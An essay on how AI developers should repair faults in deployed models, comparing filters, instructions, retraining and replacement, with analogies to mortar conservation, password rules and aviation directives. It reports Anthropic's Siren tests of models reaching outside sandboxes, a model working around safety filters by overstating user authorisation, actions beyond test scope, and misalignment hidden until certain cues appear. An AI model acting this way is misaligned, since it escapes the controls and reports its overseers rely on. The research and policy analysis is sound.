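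| Further training | Weeks | Moderate, mostly for data and testing | Every use of the retrained version | Weakens earlier safety training |
| Replacement | Months | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Only users who move to the new model | Almost anything may change |

None of these patches automatically reaches downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Filters mainly inconvenience users with harmless questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the 9 June announcement of two versions of one model, says that Fable's filters would sometimes catch harmless requests but would act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic passed the requests they caught to an older model, so the user still got an answer. It has since narrowed the filters. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that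 Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before. A regulator should ask for evidence of this, because a weaker filter would also block fewer requests.

Restricting a model's tools gives the firmest control. InfoQ (2026) summarises Anthropic's view that instructions, filters and training can influence what a model does but cannot guarantee it, whereas limits on its access to files, networks and programs set a hard boundary. But one of the behaviours in Anthropic's October report was Claude getting around limits in its web-fetching tool, so a developer has to check that the boundary holds. This kind of patch also doesn't fix the medicines fault, because the harm there comes from what the model says.

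For the medicines chatbot, a sensible developer would probably add an instruction on the first day and a filter within the week, then decide whether the model needed further training. An instruction alone would not cover an app that another company has built on the model with its own instructions.

### What further training can damage

Further training seems the most thorough repair short of replacement, since it changes the weights, but it is also the least predictable. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that every round of fine-tuning risks weakening a model's earlier safety training, even if the new examples are harmless, and calls this a structural property of fine-tuning. The pharmacy chain that fine-tunes a chatbot on its product leaflets could therefore make it less safe on subjects the leaflets don't mention.

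A developer that tests only whether its patch worked can miss this damage. *SPQR* (2025) scored image-generating models on safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness before and after benign fine-tuning. In many cases, the models began producing harmful output again while quality and prompt adherence held steady or improved.

Some training methods can limit the damage. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested six methods from continual learning, which studies how to teach a model new things without erasing old ones. The experiments trained three small models (LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, with between 2 and 7 billion weights) on school mathematics, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and writing code. The methods preserved safety both when the training data was harmless and when it had harmful examples mixed in. The best was DER, a memory-based method that keeps earlier examples and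 reuses them during the new training. These results are encouraging, but the models were far weaker than those at the frontier, so it would be premature to write DER into a statute.

More troublingly, repairs may not last. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to produce insecure code when users asked for programming help. The model then lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies: diluting the bad training examples with a larger number of good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and adding a note to the bad examples that presents the behaviour as acceptable in that setting. Treated models behaved well on simple questions and on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness. But the remedies could leave misbehaviour that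 reappeared when a conversation contained certain cues.

These researchers deliberately trained their models on bad examples, which a developer making a repair would not do, so the experiments do not show how often an ordinary patch hides a fault. They do show that passing a standard test is weak evidence that a fault has been fixed. Painting over a damp wall can similarly hide the problem for a few months. After any patch to the weights, the developer should repeat the tests in settings that resemble the one where the fault appeared, and again some weeks later if it has since trained the model further.

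### Repairing Mythos 5 or replacing it

If repairs are this uncertain, perhaps a developer should replace a faulty model instead. Anthropic's figures for November 2026 seem at first to support that. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios involving sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Mythos 5 used material from outside its sandbox in 39% of cases and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, a fall of more than 90%. The new model is also cheaper to use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices a fifth below Mythos 5's launch prices.

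Judged by good practice in November, then, Mythos 5 was in disrepair, although nobody could have said so in June.

Anthropic also tested what happens when a developer repairs a model's surroundings and leaves the model unchanged. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something useful just outside it. According to Faisal, Siren has 26 such sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, and six models ran in them without the safeguards that Anthropic's products normally have. Siren's strictest measure counts only cases where a model used outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of its task allowed. Mythos 5 did this in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models in 0.6% to 1.6%.

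Anthropic then changed the instructions to name the type of sandbox and list six rules, including one to stop and say so if the model needed something it had not been given. Every model became 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and an automatic check on commands before they ran reduced the strictest measure to zero for five of the models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

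The old model with repaired surroundings therefore did better on this measure than the new model with no repairs, and its weights did not have to change. Part of the fault was in the instructions. Faisal reports that removing text that gave a model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, made five of the six models 23 to 26 percentage points less likely to reach outside. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure made a difference of at most 6 points.

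The comparison is limited because the scenarios were artificial and built to tempt the models, so the percentages do not measure how often any of this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic wrote both the test and the remedies, and a few plain sentences might work less well on another kind of fault. Anthropic also warns, as 杨 reports, that the remedies do not replace configuring the sandbox properly. The replacement has not cured everything either, since the newest models still reached outside in 21% to 32% of Siren's scenarios when they had no extra instructions. Anthropic is not entirely sure why they misuse what they find so much less often, so it cannot promise that the next model will keep this improvement.

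A stronger reason for requiring repair first is that a replacement can take months. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A user exposed to a dangerous fault should not have to wait five months when new instructions could remove most of it in a day. The law should not excuse a developer from a repair deadline because a new model is coming. Once the new model is out and has passed its tests, though, withdrawing the old one with proper notice should count as a repair.

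A replacement model has its own faults, some too rare for pre-release testing to find. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

### How many tests a patch needs

Suppose the medicines chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 questions about combining drugs, and a patch meant to improve its tone might have raised that to 2 in 1,000. If people ask it 10 million such questions a week, that increase would mean 10,000 more dangerous answers a week. How many questions must the developer ask each version to find out whether the rate has risen?

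The usual calculation needs two choices. A significance level of 5% means accepting a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. A power of 80% means having an 80% chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. For a two-sided test, which looks for change in either direction, the corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. If the two failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of trials for each version is approximately:

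n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, the part in square brackets is 0.002995 and the divisor is 0.000001. The result is about 23,500 trials per version, or 47,000 in all. The number is large because failures are rare. Even after 23,500 questions, the developer would expect only about 24 dangerous answers from the old version and 47 from the new one.

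Detecting common faults takes far fewer trials. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of a test in 9 of 43 runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. A fault that frequent has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs, while a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs has only a 4% chance of appearing at least once in 43.

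At Mythos 5.2's prices, generating 47,000 short answers costs about $1,100, with 500 tokens (fragments of words) in each question and 500 in each answer. Running an agent on 47,000 tasks costs about $113,000 if it reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 on each task.

Judging the answers is a bigger problem. A pharmacist who spent one minute on each would need nearly 800 hours. The developer could have another model pick out the suspicious answers, but if that model wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones, there would be about 235 false alarms for each version, several times the number of real failures. A pharmacist could still check all the flagged answers in about nine hours, but the test would then depend on how many dangerous answers the other model had missed.

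A duty to test every patch this thoroughly for every kind of harm would be unworkable. A developer that checked a harmless patch for 100 kinds of harm would expect about five apparent changes by chance and would have to investigate each one. It would also miss one in five real doublings. Developers would respond by patching less often, which would defeat the purpose of a maintenance duty.

Small regressions can also accumulate without showing up in any single test. If each of ten patches raised the failure rate by a tenth, the final rate would be 2.6 times the original. Detecting a single step, such as a rise from 1 to 1.1 failures per 1,000 trials, would take about 1.6 million trials per version, while comparing the tenth version with the saved release copy would take about 11,000. The draft definition above therefore names both the version replaced and the version first released.

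Choosing harder questions helps more than adding questions. If the developer collects questions that the old version fails 10% of the time, it can detect a rise to 20% with about 200 trials per version. This test doesn't directly measure the failure rate in ordinary use, but it gives an early warning and is small enough for most developers to run on every patch. The questions must differ in substance, because 200 rewordings of a single question are closer to one trial than to 200.

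A workable rule would therefore match the testing to the type of patch. For a changed instruction or a narrower filter, the developer would run the hard questions for each serious harm and release the change to a small share of users first. For further training or a new model, it would run the full comparison with the saved release copy, for the few harms where a doubling would injure many people. The developer should be able to release an urgent patch before the full tests if it completes them within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks. Otherwise OpenAI's staff would have had to leave the sycophantic version unchanged that Sunday night while they waited for the results.

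## How conservation specifies materials, and when the specification was wrong

No law yet specifies whether an AI developer must correct a fault with a filter, a new instruction or further training. The owner of a listed building has less freedom, because the council can control even the mortar between the bricks. Conservation specialists have made serious mistakes in recommending mortars more than once, and those mistakes are a good test of whether prescribing methods keeps outdated practice in use.

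### Consent as a control on materials

Under section 7 of the 1990 Act, works need consent if they would affect a listed building's character. The section doesn't specify materials, so officials have to work out what this means for paint or slate. *Listed Building Consent* (Morrice 2021), a Historic England advice note, explains that the same job may need consent if done one way but not another. An owner can put fresh limewash on a limewashed wall without consent, but needs consent to switch to a modern paint that traps moisture. Replacing a few broken slates with matching ones doesn't need consent either, but replacing split slates with sawn ones may. "Matching" covers composition, performance and provenance as well as appearance.

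Councils turn this into blunter rules. Camden Council requires consent for materials or methods that differ from the original. Ashford Borough Council's *Repointing* requires it for any change from the existing mortar mix, and for repointing (renewing the outer mortar in the joints) across a whole elevation. The two rules conflict for an old wall that somebody repointed in cement in 1965, because putting lime back would match the original but change the existing mix. A rule that protects the existing material can easily protect an earlier mistake. Williams notes that owners can sometimes remove damaging modern additions without consent, though it is wise to get the council's agreement first.

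If the works need consent, the council has to know their extent, method and materials before it decides. Cornwall Council's *Advice for works to historic buildings* says officers may ask for the specification of the mortar and its aggregate (the sand or grit in it), with photographs of trial panels. The council can attach conditions to its consent, such as requiring workers to remove old pointing by hand. An owner who breaks a condition risks enforcement or prosecution, but the council can vary a condition if a better solution emerges during the works.

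A repairs notice can control materials too. Guy and Lewis want notices to specify matching materials and methods "as far as practicable". They add that the schedule of works can refer to current British Standards or require the owner to follow a specialist's recommendations. Such references save the council a lot of drafting, but the notice then includes any mistakes in the standard.

The architect Eleanor Jolliffe points out that listing does not set a standard of workmanship, and that owners do not have to consult a conservation professional. An owner can get consent for the right lime and then hire someone who mixes it badly.

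### Why the mortar should wear out first

An old solid wall takes up moisture from its surroundings and releases it when the air is drier. Lime mortar is porous, so much of that moisture can evaporate through the joints. The water carries dissolved salts, which crystallise where it evaporates, and any water still in the pores expands when it freezes. Both processes gradually break up the surface. Conservators call mortar "sacrificial" when it is softer and more porous than the brick or stone, because most of the damage then happens in the joints, which a mason can rake out and refill every few decades.

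Hard cement pointing shifts damage from the joint to the masonry. Moisture can't easily pass through the joint, so it leaves through the brick or stone beside it, where salts and frost do their damage. After some years the pointing may be intact while the stone around it has crumbled. Owners can replace mortar, but not the original face of a medieval stone. Historic England says that using cement-based mortar in place of softer lime causes "permanent damage" to the historic fabric.

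A mortar that is too weak, however, fails in the first hard winters. *Analysis of Lime Capping Mortars After Two Decades of Carbonating* describes trials that began in 1993 at Corfe Castle, a ruin on an exposed hill in Dorset. The trials used 13 lime-based mixes on the top of a wall, where the mortar had to resist the weather but still give way before the stone did. No single measure of strength could identify the best mix, and comparing them took years of exposure to the weather.

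### How cement took over

Lime was the normal binder in British mortar for centuries. *Hydraulic Lime Production Coming Full Circle*, by Figueiredo, Henry and Holmes, describes how builders rapidly adopted Portland cement from the late nineteenth century. Manufacturers then made it progressively stronger, which helped engineers building large structures but was disastrous for the mortar and render on most traditional buildings. By the time people understood the damage, cement was the normal binder throughout British construction.

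According to Henry (2018), in *Hot-mixed mortars*, the damage became apparent from the middle of the twentieth century, and conservation practitioners welcomed a revival of lime in the 1970s. Much of their new practice came from repairs to the west front of Wells Cathedral, which began in 1974. Wider acceptance took longer. *Hot Mixed Mortars* (2017), from the Engine Shed, Scotland's national building conservation centre, says specialists had generally considered lime the best repair material for the previous 25 years, or since about 1992. These dates put roughly four decades between the first visible damage and general agreement on the remedy. Historic England's warning about permanent damage appears in a 2010 advice note.

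No conservation rule had required builders to use cement. They used it because it worked well on new buildings and everyone knew how to handle it. The episode therefore doesn't show a prescribed method holding back a better one. If anything, it supports prescription. Listing began in the late 1940s, and a firm rule at that time requiring old walls to be repaired with the kind of mortar they already had would have prevented a great deal of damage.

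### The lime revival's own mistakes

Burning limestone in a kiln produces quicklime. Adding water to quicklime, known as slaking, gives off heat and produces the lime that binds a mortar. Plenty of water makes a putty. The conservators at Wells mixed one part of putty with about three parts of aggregate. They developed the mix by practical experiment and, Henry says, ignored historical sources. It suited fragile limestone sculpture and sheltered walls, but some of these mortars failed in exposed places, often because of frost.

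During the 1990s, the architects and surveyors who specify materials turned to hydraulic lime, which is made from limestone containing reactive clay and can set under water. It hardened faster than lime putty and resisted salt and frost better. Its use spread to jobs that did not need its strength, including internal plastering. In the early 2000s, many practitioners began to worry that it was too strong for most old buildings.

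A change in the official standard had made it harder to specify a weak enough lime. The 1966 British Standard for building limes recognised a weak "semi-hydraulic" lime, and the 1972 edition put its crushing strength between 0.7 and 2.0 megapascals (MPa). In 1995 a new standard, BS EN 459, introduced three grades of "natural hydraulic lime" (NHL). The weakest, NHL 2, had to reach between 2 and 7 MPa, so it started at the top of the old range, and the strongest, NHL 5, had to reach between 5 and 15. The weak lime that builders had once used across much of the country no longer had a standard. A council officer who wrote "hydraulic lime to the current British Standard" into a repairs notice would have ruled out the closest match for many original mortars.

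The standard was only one cause of the weak lime's disappearance. Two English producers had already stopped making it, in 1990 and 1993, and Figueiredo and colleagues blame legal obstacles and strong marketing by European competitors. When the Lincolnshire firm Singleton Birch later tried to revive it, there was little demand. Specifiers may have been reluctant to choose a material that did not conform to a standard, but that is only a plausible guess. This episode is the closest the history of mortar comes to a written specification shutting out a better material.

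The grades were also unreliable. A doctoral project at the University of Bath, funded by Historic England and finished in 2017, examined 16 hydraulic limes that were on the market in 2014. The researchers made workable mortars from 11 of them and crushed samples at intervals. After 28 days, every NHL 3.5 mortar and one NHL 2 mortar were stronger than the weakest NHL 5 mortar. After two years, an NHL 2 mortar was the third strongest overall. Someone who bought the lowest grade to protect soft stone could therefore have ended up with one of the strongest mortars.

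They could not have learned this from the official test. To make results comparable between laboratories, it used a method borrowed from the cement standard and a mix that no mason could work with. It also stopped at 28 days. Cement has gained about 80% of its strength by then, but hydraulic lime keeps hardening for more than two years and can at least double its 28-day strength. Products did not reliably pass the test either. When two laboratories tested one manufacturer's NHL 5 strictly by the official method, both found its strength far below the minimum.

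There is less evidence of harm in real buildings. Figueiredo and colleagues show sandstone decaying around intact NHL 3.5 pointing 18 years after the work, and a wall of chalk cob (a mixture of chalk and earth) that collapsed after NHL render trapped moisture. But nobody has counted how many walls with the same mortars remain sound, and the researchers say there is little objective evidence of whether, why or how such problems happen.

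### Is hot-mixed lime the answer?

Some practitioners have returned to an older technique, in which the mason slakes quicklime together with the sand. The heat of the reaction gives hot-mixed mortar its name. Analysts who examined thousands of historic samples found that most contained far more lime than the Wells mix, often one part lime to one and a half parts aggregate. Such a rich mortar is almost impossible to make from putty, because putty holds too much water. Quicklime expands as it slakes, so one part quicklime to three parts sand can give the equivalent of two parts putty to three parts sand, the historic proportion.

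Stone Specialist's *Hot mix is the hot new topic in lime mortars* reports that the Building Limes Forum, a group that promotes lime, told the industry that it should be using hot mixes and that hydraulic lime might be as bad for stone as cement. Most of the evidence for this view comes from old mortars that have lasted for centuries. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because most of the hot-mixed mortars that failed are gone and cannot be sampled. More useful evidence comes from a review for Historic Environment Scotland of 24 projects from 1990 to 2015 that used hot-mixed lime as harling, a rough external render. The only unacceptable deterioration it found was due to poor detailing.

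Research conflicts on whether hot-mixed mortars resist salt and frost. Henry cites work at the University of Dundee suggesting that their pore structure makes them resistant. But *The impact of lime mortar mix design on its environmental resilience*, a study from Bath, tested repair mortars in the laboratory and at Bennerley Viaduct in the East Midlands, and found that including hot-mixed non-hydraulic lime made them less resistant to both. The lime created more large pores, with those above 0.01 mm linked to frost damage and those above 0.001 mm to salt damage. The findings may be compatible, since mixes and mixing methods vary and Henry had warned that these mortars could fail in exposed places. Historic England's *Mortars testing* says there is little scientific evidence to explain their reported success, and few test results to give people the confidence to use them widely.

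Requiring hot mixing by law would be premature, just as requiring lime putty in 1980 or hydraulic lime in 2000 would have been a mistake. Henry recommends copying a historic mortar where it has performed well. Otherwise, the specifier should decide what the mortar has to do on that wall, then choose materials that will do it, and only then consider how to mix them. This is close to an outcome rule, but it depends on a specifier who can judge what the wall needs.

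Conservators recognised both of their mistakes with lime faster than the building trade had recognised its mistake with cement. Cement dominated for most of a century before the lime revival. Lime putty lost ground after about 20 years, and Historic England was publishing doubts about hydraulic lime within about 25. Conservators were faster because by the 1990s they had specialists to inspect old repairs, and a public body was willing to pay for tests of a product that its own professionals were specifying.

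### Lead thefts and warmer windows

A specification can also become outdated when nobody has made a technical mistake. Lead is a durable and traditional covering for church roofs, but its scrap value attracts thieves, and rain comes in where they have stripped it. Replacing it with more lead may attract thieves again. A common substitute is terne-coated stainless steel, which has a thin tin-based coating that weathers to a dull grey. Churches in exempt denominations seek permission for it through their own systems. For gutters and downpipes on other listed buildings, Morrice likewise says that owners should repair lead with lead unless theft is a problem, in which case they may use another metal if the council accepts the justification.

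Concern about energy use has put similar pressure on the advice about windows. Historic England still usually prefers secondary glazing, an extra pane on the inside, to double glazing where the window itself is significant. Secondary glazing can often perform better. Because an owner can remove it, it also generally needs no consent if fitting it does not damage the frame, shutters or panelling. But Historic England's Advice Note 18, on energy and carbon, now identifies low-risk improvements that heritage policy would normally accept.

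Some councils have gone further. An article in Context (2026), the journal of the Institute of Historic Building Conservation, describes how the London borough of Kensington and Chelsea gave general consent in 2023 for secondary glazing in Grade II buildings, and for double glazing where the existing window dated from after the building was listed. From March 2026 it also allowed double glazing in the existing timber frames of certain standard sash windows in three conservation areas, if the owner could show that the existing glass was not historic and hand-blown. The council recognised that an old frame may hold modern glass that nobody has a reason to keep, a distinction the older advice had largely missed.

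### Ways to depart from the usual method

An owner who wants to make an unconventional repair can apply for consent in the ordinary way. Historic England accepts such a repair if the owner can show, before starting work, that it will cause no long-term damage and will either lose less of the original fabric or have other major benefits. Its example is steel or resin reinforcement that lets a carpenter keep a weakened historic beam.

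*Consent orders for listed buildings* (Smith, 2026) reports that councils in England received 25,600 applications for listed building consent in 2023/24 and granted 92%, but decided only 77% on time. It also reports that the number of conservation officers has fallen by more than a third since 2008. The high approval rate does not prove that councils welcome new methods, because it covers every kind of work and discouraged owners may never apply. The delays show why people want a way to avoid applying for consent each time.

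A heritage partnership agreement sets out in advance how an owner will manage a particular building or group of buildings. Historic England's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act case studies* includes one for Stow Maries, a First World War aerodrome in Essex, which covers routine items such as partitions, flooring and services. A local consent order covers more owners because it gives consent for specified works to any building in its scope. Kensington and Chelsea has done this for windows and for solar panels.

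Ministers can make a national listed building consent order, but they have yet to complete the first. The pilot covers the Canal & River Trust, a charity with 2,474 listed buildings in England, most of them locks, bridges and other engineering structures. According to Crowe (2026), in *Piloting a national listed building consent order*, the trust deals with some 80 planning authorities, which do not always agree. Some demand full consent to replace modern lock gates that are probably only 25 years old. The work is also repetitive. Crowe's figures, in the same issue of Context, show that between April 2020 and February 2026 the trust obtained consent for works to 108 bridges and locks, and clearance to proceed without consent on another 225.

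Under the draft order, the trust would follow a methodology agreed with Historic England, and its own heritage advisers would approve routine works and sign them off. Letting an organisation check its own work is risky, so the draft requires a public register of works, an annual report to Historic England, and a government review within three years and every five years after that. The reviews are particularly valuable because without them nobody would have to check whether the agreed methods were still right. But both Houses of Parliament must approve the order, and Crowe writes that the trust began work on it almost 14 years ago.

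Other groups want a national order for energy improvements. *Retrofit or Ruin*, a report by the property company Grosvenor, calls for automatic consent for low-risk measures, according to Building Engineer's *Move with the times*. Historic Houses suggests that the order cover secondary glazing, insulation between floors, solar panels and heat pumps. Both speak for owners, who would save time and money, but conservation officers would also have more time for difficult cases. Smith, Historic England's policy director, thinks the idea is worth considering but sees the variety of buildings and materials across the country as a problem.

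Mortar suggests how serious that problem could be. Suppose ministers had made an order in 2000 allowing anyone to repoint a listed building in hydraulic lime that met the British Standard. Without the order, conservation officers might well have approved much of that work, because hydraulic lime was fashionable, but they would have seen the applications, and the more sceptical officers could have refused. A national order is safest for works that an owner can undo cheaply, such as secondary glazing, and much less safe for anything that sets hard inside a wall.

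### The cost of specialised methods

A prescribed method is useful only if enough people know how to carry it out. Historic Houses' *Endangered Spaces* (2026), citing the Institute of Historic Building Conservation, reports that fewer than 250 of the 350,000 construction companies registered in Great Britain are accredited to repair listed buildings. England alone has more than 2,000 listed buildings for each accredited firm.

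The shortage is real, but this figure probably exaggerates it. Owners do not have to use an accredited firm, and some very good masons will never have applied for accreditation. Many of the 350,000 companies also do work unrelated to old buildings. It would be more useful to count the people who can competently mix and apply lime.

Historic Houses also reports that its members spend an average of £160,000 a year per property on essential repairs and maintenance. Its members own castles and country houses, so this average is a poor guide to the cost of maintaining a listed cottage. Smaller buildings can still be expensive to repair. Context describes a small church at Wreay in Cumbria whose unusual windows, some with stained glass set on thin sheets of alabaster, cost over £80,000 to repair, which required help from donors. The general cost of repair and maintenance has risen 21.4% since 2021,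 and most repairs carry 20% VAT, while new buildings carry none.

Lost skills can keep a bad method in use even after experts have rejected it. As builders moved to cement, fewer of them learned to work with lime, and anyone who wanted lime had to pay more or wait longer. Historic Environment Scotland sees the same danger in the spread of hydraulic lime, which has left fewer people familiar with traditional quicklime mortars. A rule requiring a scarce technique could help revive it by guaranteeing work for people who learn it. In the meantime, some owners would put off repairs because they could not find or afford anyone to do them.

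### What made the mistakes correctable

Historic England prefers new work to be reversible, meaning it can later be undone without harming the historic fabric. Secondary glazing easily qualifies, but cement often does not, because cutting hard mortar out of a joint can chip the brick or stone, and removing a hard render may do more harm than leaving it. If a soft lime mix turns out to be wrong, it does less damage than cement while in place and is easier to remove.

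Limiting the amount of work limits the damage from a bad choice. For timber decay and similar threats, Historic England recommends the minimum interference that will achieve reasonable long-term stability. A mason applying this principle to mortar would repoint only the joints that have failed. If the new mix proves too hard, it affects only part of the wall, and the old mortar beside it shows what should have been used.

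Records also helped. Over 25 years the Scottish Lime Centre Trust collected mortar analyses from medieval to post-war buildings, and it took evidence of this kind to show that the Wells mix contained too little lime. The researchers at Corfe Castle kept a sealed sample of every mix indoors so that they could compare it two decades later with mortar that had weathered outside.

Most of the technical detail was in guidance, which Historic England can rewrite without asking Parliament. It published its advice on changes to historic buildings in 2010, revised it in 2016 and reissued it in December 2025. Parliament did not have to amend section 7 when conservators gave up cement, or when they began to doubt hydraulic lime. The product standard was slower to change. BS EN 459 left out the weak lime found in many old walls, and 23 years later, in 2018, there was still no standard for specifying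 it.

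## Whether to prescribe the methods of AI maintenance

A statute that specified which patches AI developers must use would deny them the freedom that conservators had to change their minds about lime. Leaving methods out of the statute altogether carries a different risk. Several industries have already tried both approaches and some compromises between them.

### One fault and three rules

A method rule for the chatbot that gives dangerous advice about combining medicines could read: "Within seven days of discovering the fault, the developer must install a filter that blocks any answer recommending two medicines together, unless the national medicines database lists the combination as safe."

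An outcome rule would leave out the filter: "Within seven days of discovering the fault, the developer must ensure that the system gives no more than one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions about combining medicines."

Or the law could make the developer write its own rules and follow them: "The developer must keep, follow and regularly update a written plan for finding, correcting and retesting dangerous answers about medicines, with a deadline for each step."

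An inspector could check the filter in an afternoon. But the filter wouldn't help a user who asks about taking a statin with grapefruit juice, because grapefruit juice isn't a medicine. The juice can be dangerous with some statins, so the developer would have complied with the law but left the user at risk.

The outcome rule would cover grapefruit juice if the test questions included it. Showing compliance takes about 3,000 varied questions. A system that gave dangerous answers at a rate of one in 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of giving none in 3,000 answers (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05), so a test with no dangerous answers is good evidence that the true rate is lower. A pharmacist who spent a minute on each answer would need 50 hours to mark them.

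The plan has the widest scope, because it can include a search for faults that nobody has thought of yet. It also gives the developer the most room to set itself lenient standards. A company that allowed itself 90 days to correct a dangerous answer would comply as fully as one that allowed itself two days.

### Which rule suits which problem

*Types of Regulation* (2016), an article in The Regulatory Review, uses the traditional name "command and control" for rules that set the methods, materials and processes a firm must use. It calls the alternatives performance-based regulation (which corresponds to the outcome rule) and management-based regulation (the plan).

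A method rule works only if the regulator knows what firms should do, and it works best when firms face similar problems. An outcome rule doesn't require that knowledge, but someone must be able to measure the outcome. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who has written much of the literature on this choice, thinks people overrate outcome rules. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese warns regulators not to treat these rules as a panacea and to think about how to enforce them.

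Requiring firms to plan suits the remaining cases. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) conclude in *Management-Based Regulation* that this approach can be effective when firms differ from each other and their results are relatively hard to monitor. They mention earlier uses in British railways and American mines, but admit that disagreement about what good management is remains a weakness.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* and firmly favour plans. They argue that AI systems vary too much and change too quickly for a regulator to set out the right design in advance. Their example is a ban on using race as a variable, which would not stop a model from discriminating by postcode. They would still allow a few narrow method rules. For instance, the law might require a chatbot to give crisis helpline details when someone asks how to harm themselves.

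Their evidence that plans work comes from other fields. American states that required factories to plan for pollution prevention had less toxic air pollution, and foodborne illness fell after food companies had to adopt safety plans. Those results are encouraging, but officials could measure pollution and illness to tell whether the plans were working, and an AI regulator would often have no such figures.

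Coglianese and Crum also doubt that performance tests can work for general-purpose AI, because it has so many uses. This is a good objection to a single test of whether a chatbot is safe, but a weaker one to a maintenance duty, which deals with one fault at a time. Once somebody has discovered that a chatbot gives wrong answers about medicines, the question of whether it still does is narrow enough to test.

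### Passwords and certified encryption

For many years employers made staff change their passwords every two or three months, on the theory that a stolen password would soon stop working. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested the theory in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), using old passwords from more than 7,700 university accounts. For 17% of the accounts, anyone who knew the previous password could guess the next one in fewer than five attempts, because people had mostly made small, predictable changes.

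The US standards institute, NIST, advised against routine password changes in 2017 and prohibited them in its 2025 guidelines. But the payment card industry's security standard, reissued in 2022, still required a change every 90 days wherever a password was the only safeguard, unless the company continuously assessed the risk to its accounts. By 2022, the evidence had not supported this method for at least 12 years.

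Lawmakers could easily make the same kind of mistake by requiring developers to retrain their models' safety behaviour every 90 days. Regular retraining would look diligent, and inspectors could check compliance by looking at the dates, but each round would risk weakening existing safeguards.

Certification can also discourage repair. US federal agencies generally have to protect sensitive data with cryptographic modules (the components that encrypt and decrypt it) that have passed a government validation scheme. The certificate covers only the version the laboratory tested, so when a vendor patches a module, the new version is uncertified. Recertification can take many months, although NIST has a faster route for fixing publicly known flaws. Until the patched version is certified, an agency may have to choose between using a certified module with a known flaw and breaking its rules to use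 the safer one.

In 2025 FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, relaxed its policy to let providers favour patched encryption modules over certified but unpatched ones. The change was sensible but came decades after the certification scheme began. Certifying AI models version by version would create the same conflict between patching and certification, and it would arise more often because developers change models far more often than vendors change encryption code.

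### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand ran into trouble with the opposite approach. Its Building Act 1991 led to a national code that set out how buildings had to perform but not how to build them. The code required outside walls to keep out water that could cause damp or damage. During the 1990s, builders put up thousands of houses with smooth, continuous cladding fixed straight onto the timber frame, often with no eaves and no drained gap behind the cladding. Many of the frames were untreated timber. Water got in through small cracks and could not get out, and the frames rotted.

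In 2009 the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes had been affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

The code required most cladding to last at least 15 years, but nobody can measure that when a wall is finished. Councils and private certifiers had to judge new products largely from documents. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May blamed weak accountability. The code also probably could not have worked without people able to judge the new methods.

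The outcome rule was only partly to blame, because some builders were following a bad method that had official approval. Untreated timber spread partly because a 1995 standard allowed it and official guidance later accepted that standard as one way to comply with the code. The government responded by tightening the approved methods, bringing back treated timber and requiring drained cavities behind riskier cladding, but it kept the performance-based code.

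The medicines fault is easier to deal with than a New Zealand wall, because a tester can ask the questions the same day. A closer parallel to the wall is a fault that stays hidden, such as the misbehaviour described earlier that disappears from standard tests and returns when a conversation contains certain cues. If the law relied only on a test result for such a fault, a developer could pass and learn of its mistake only when somebody got hurt. It would be worth requiring some procedure, such as repeating the tests in different settings a few weeks later.

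### Prescribed repairs that can change

Aviation law prescribes repairs but lets people propose alternatives. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. The directive specifies an inspection, a repair or a limit on use, usually with a deadline, and anyone who flies the aircraft without complying breaks the law. Anyone can propose a different method or timetable, but the operator has to follow the directive until the FAA agrees that the alternative provides an acceptable level of safety.

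This requires the operator, which usually knows more about its own aircraft than an official does, to justify a departure. It does not protect passengers if the directive itself is too weak. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft. The FAA's replacement directive, in November 2020, required new flight-control software.

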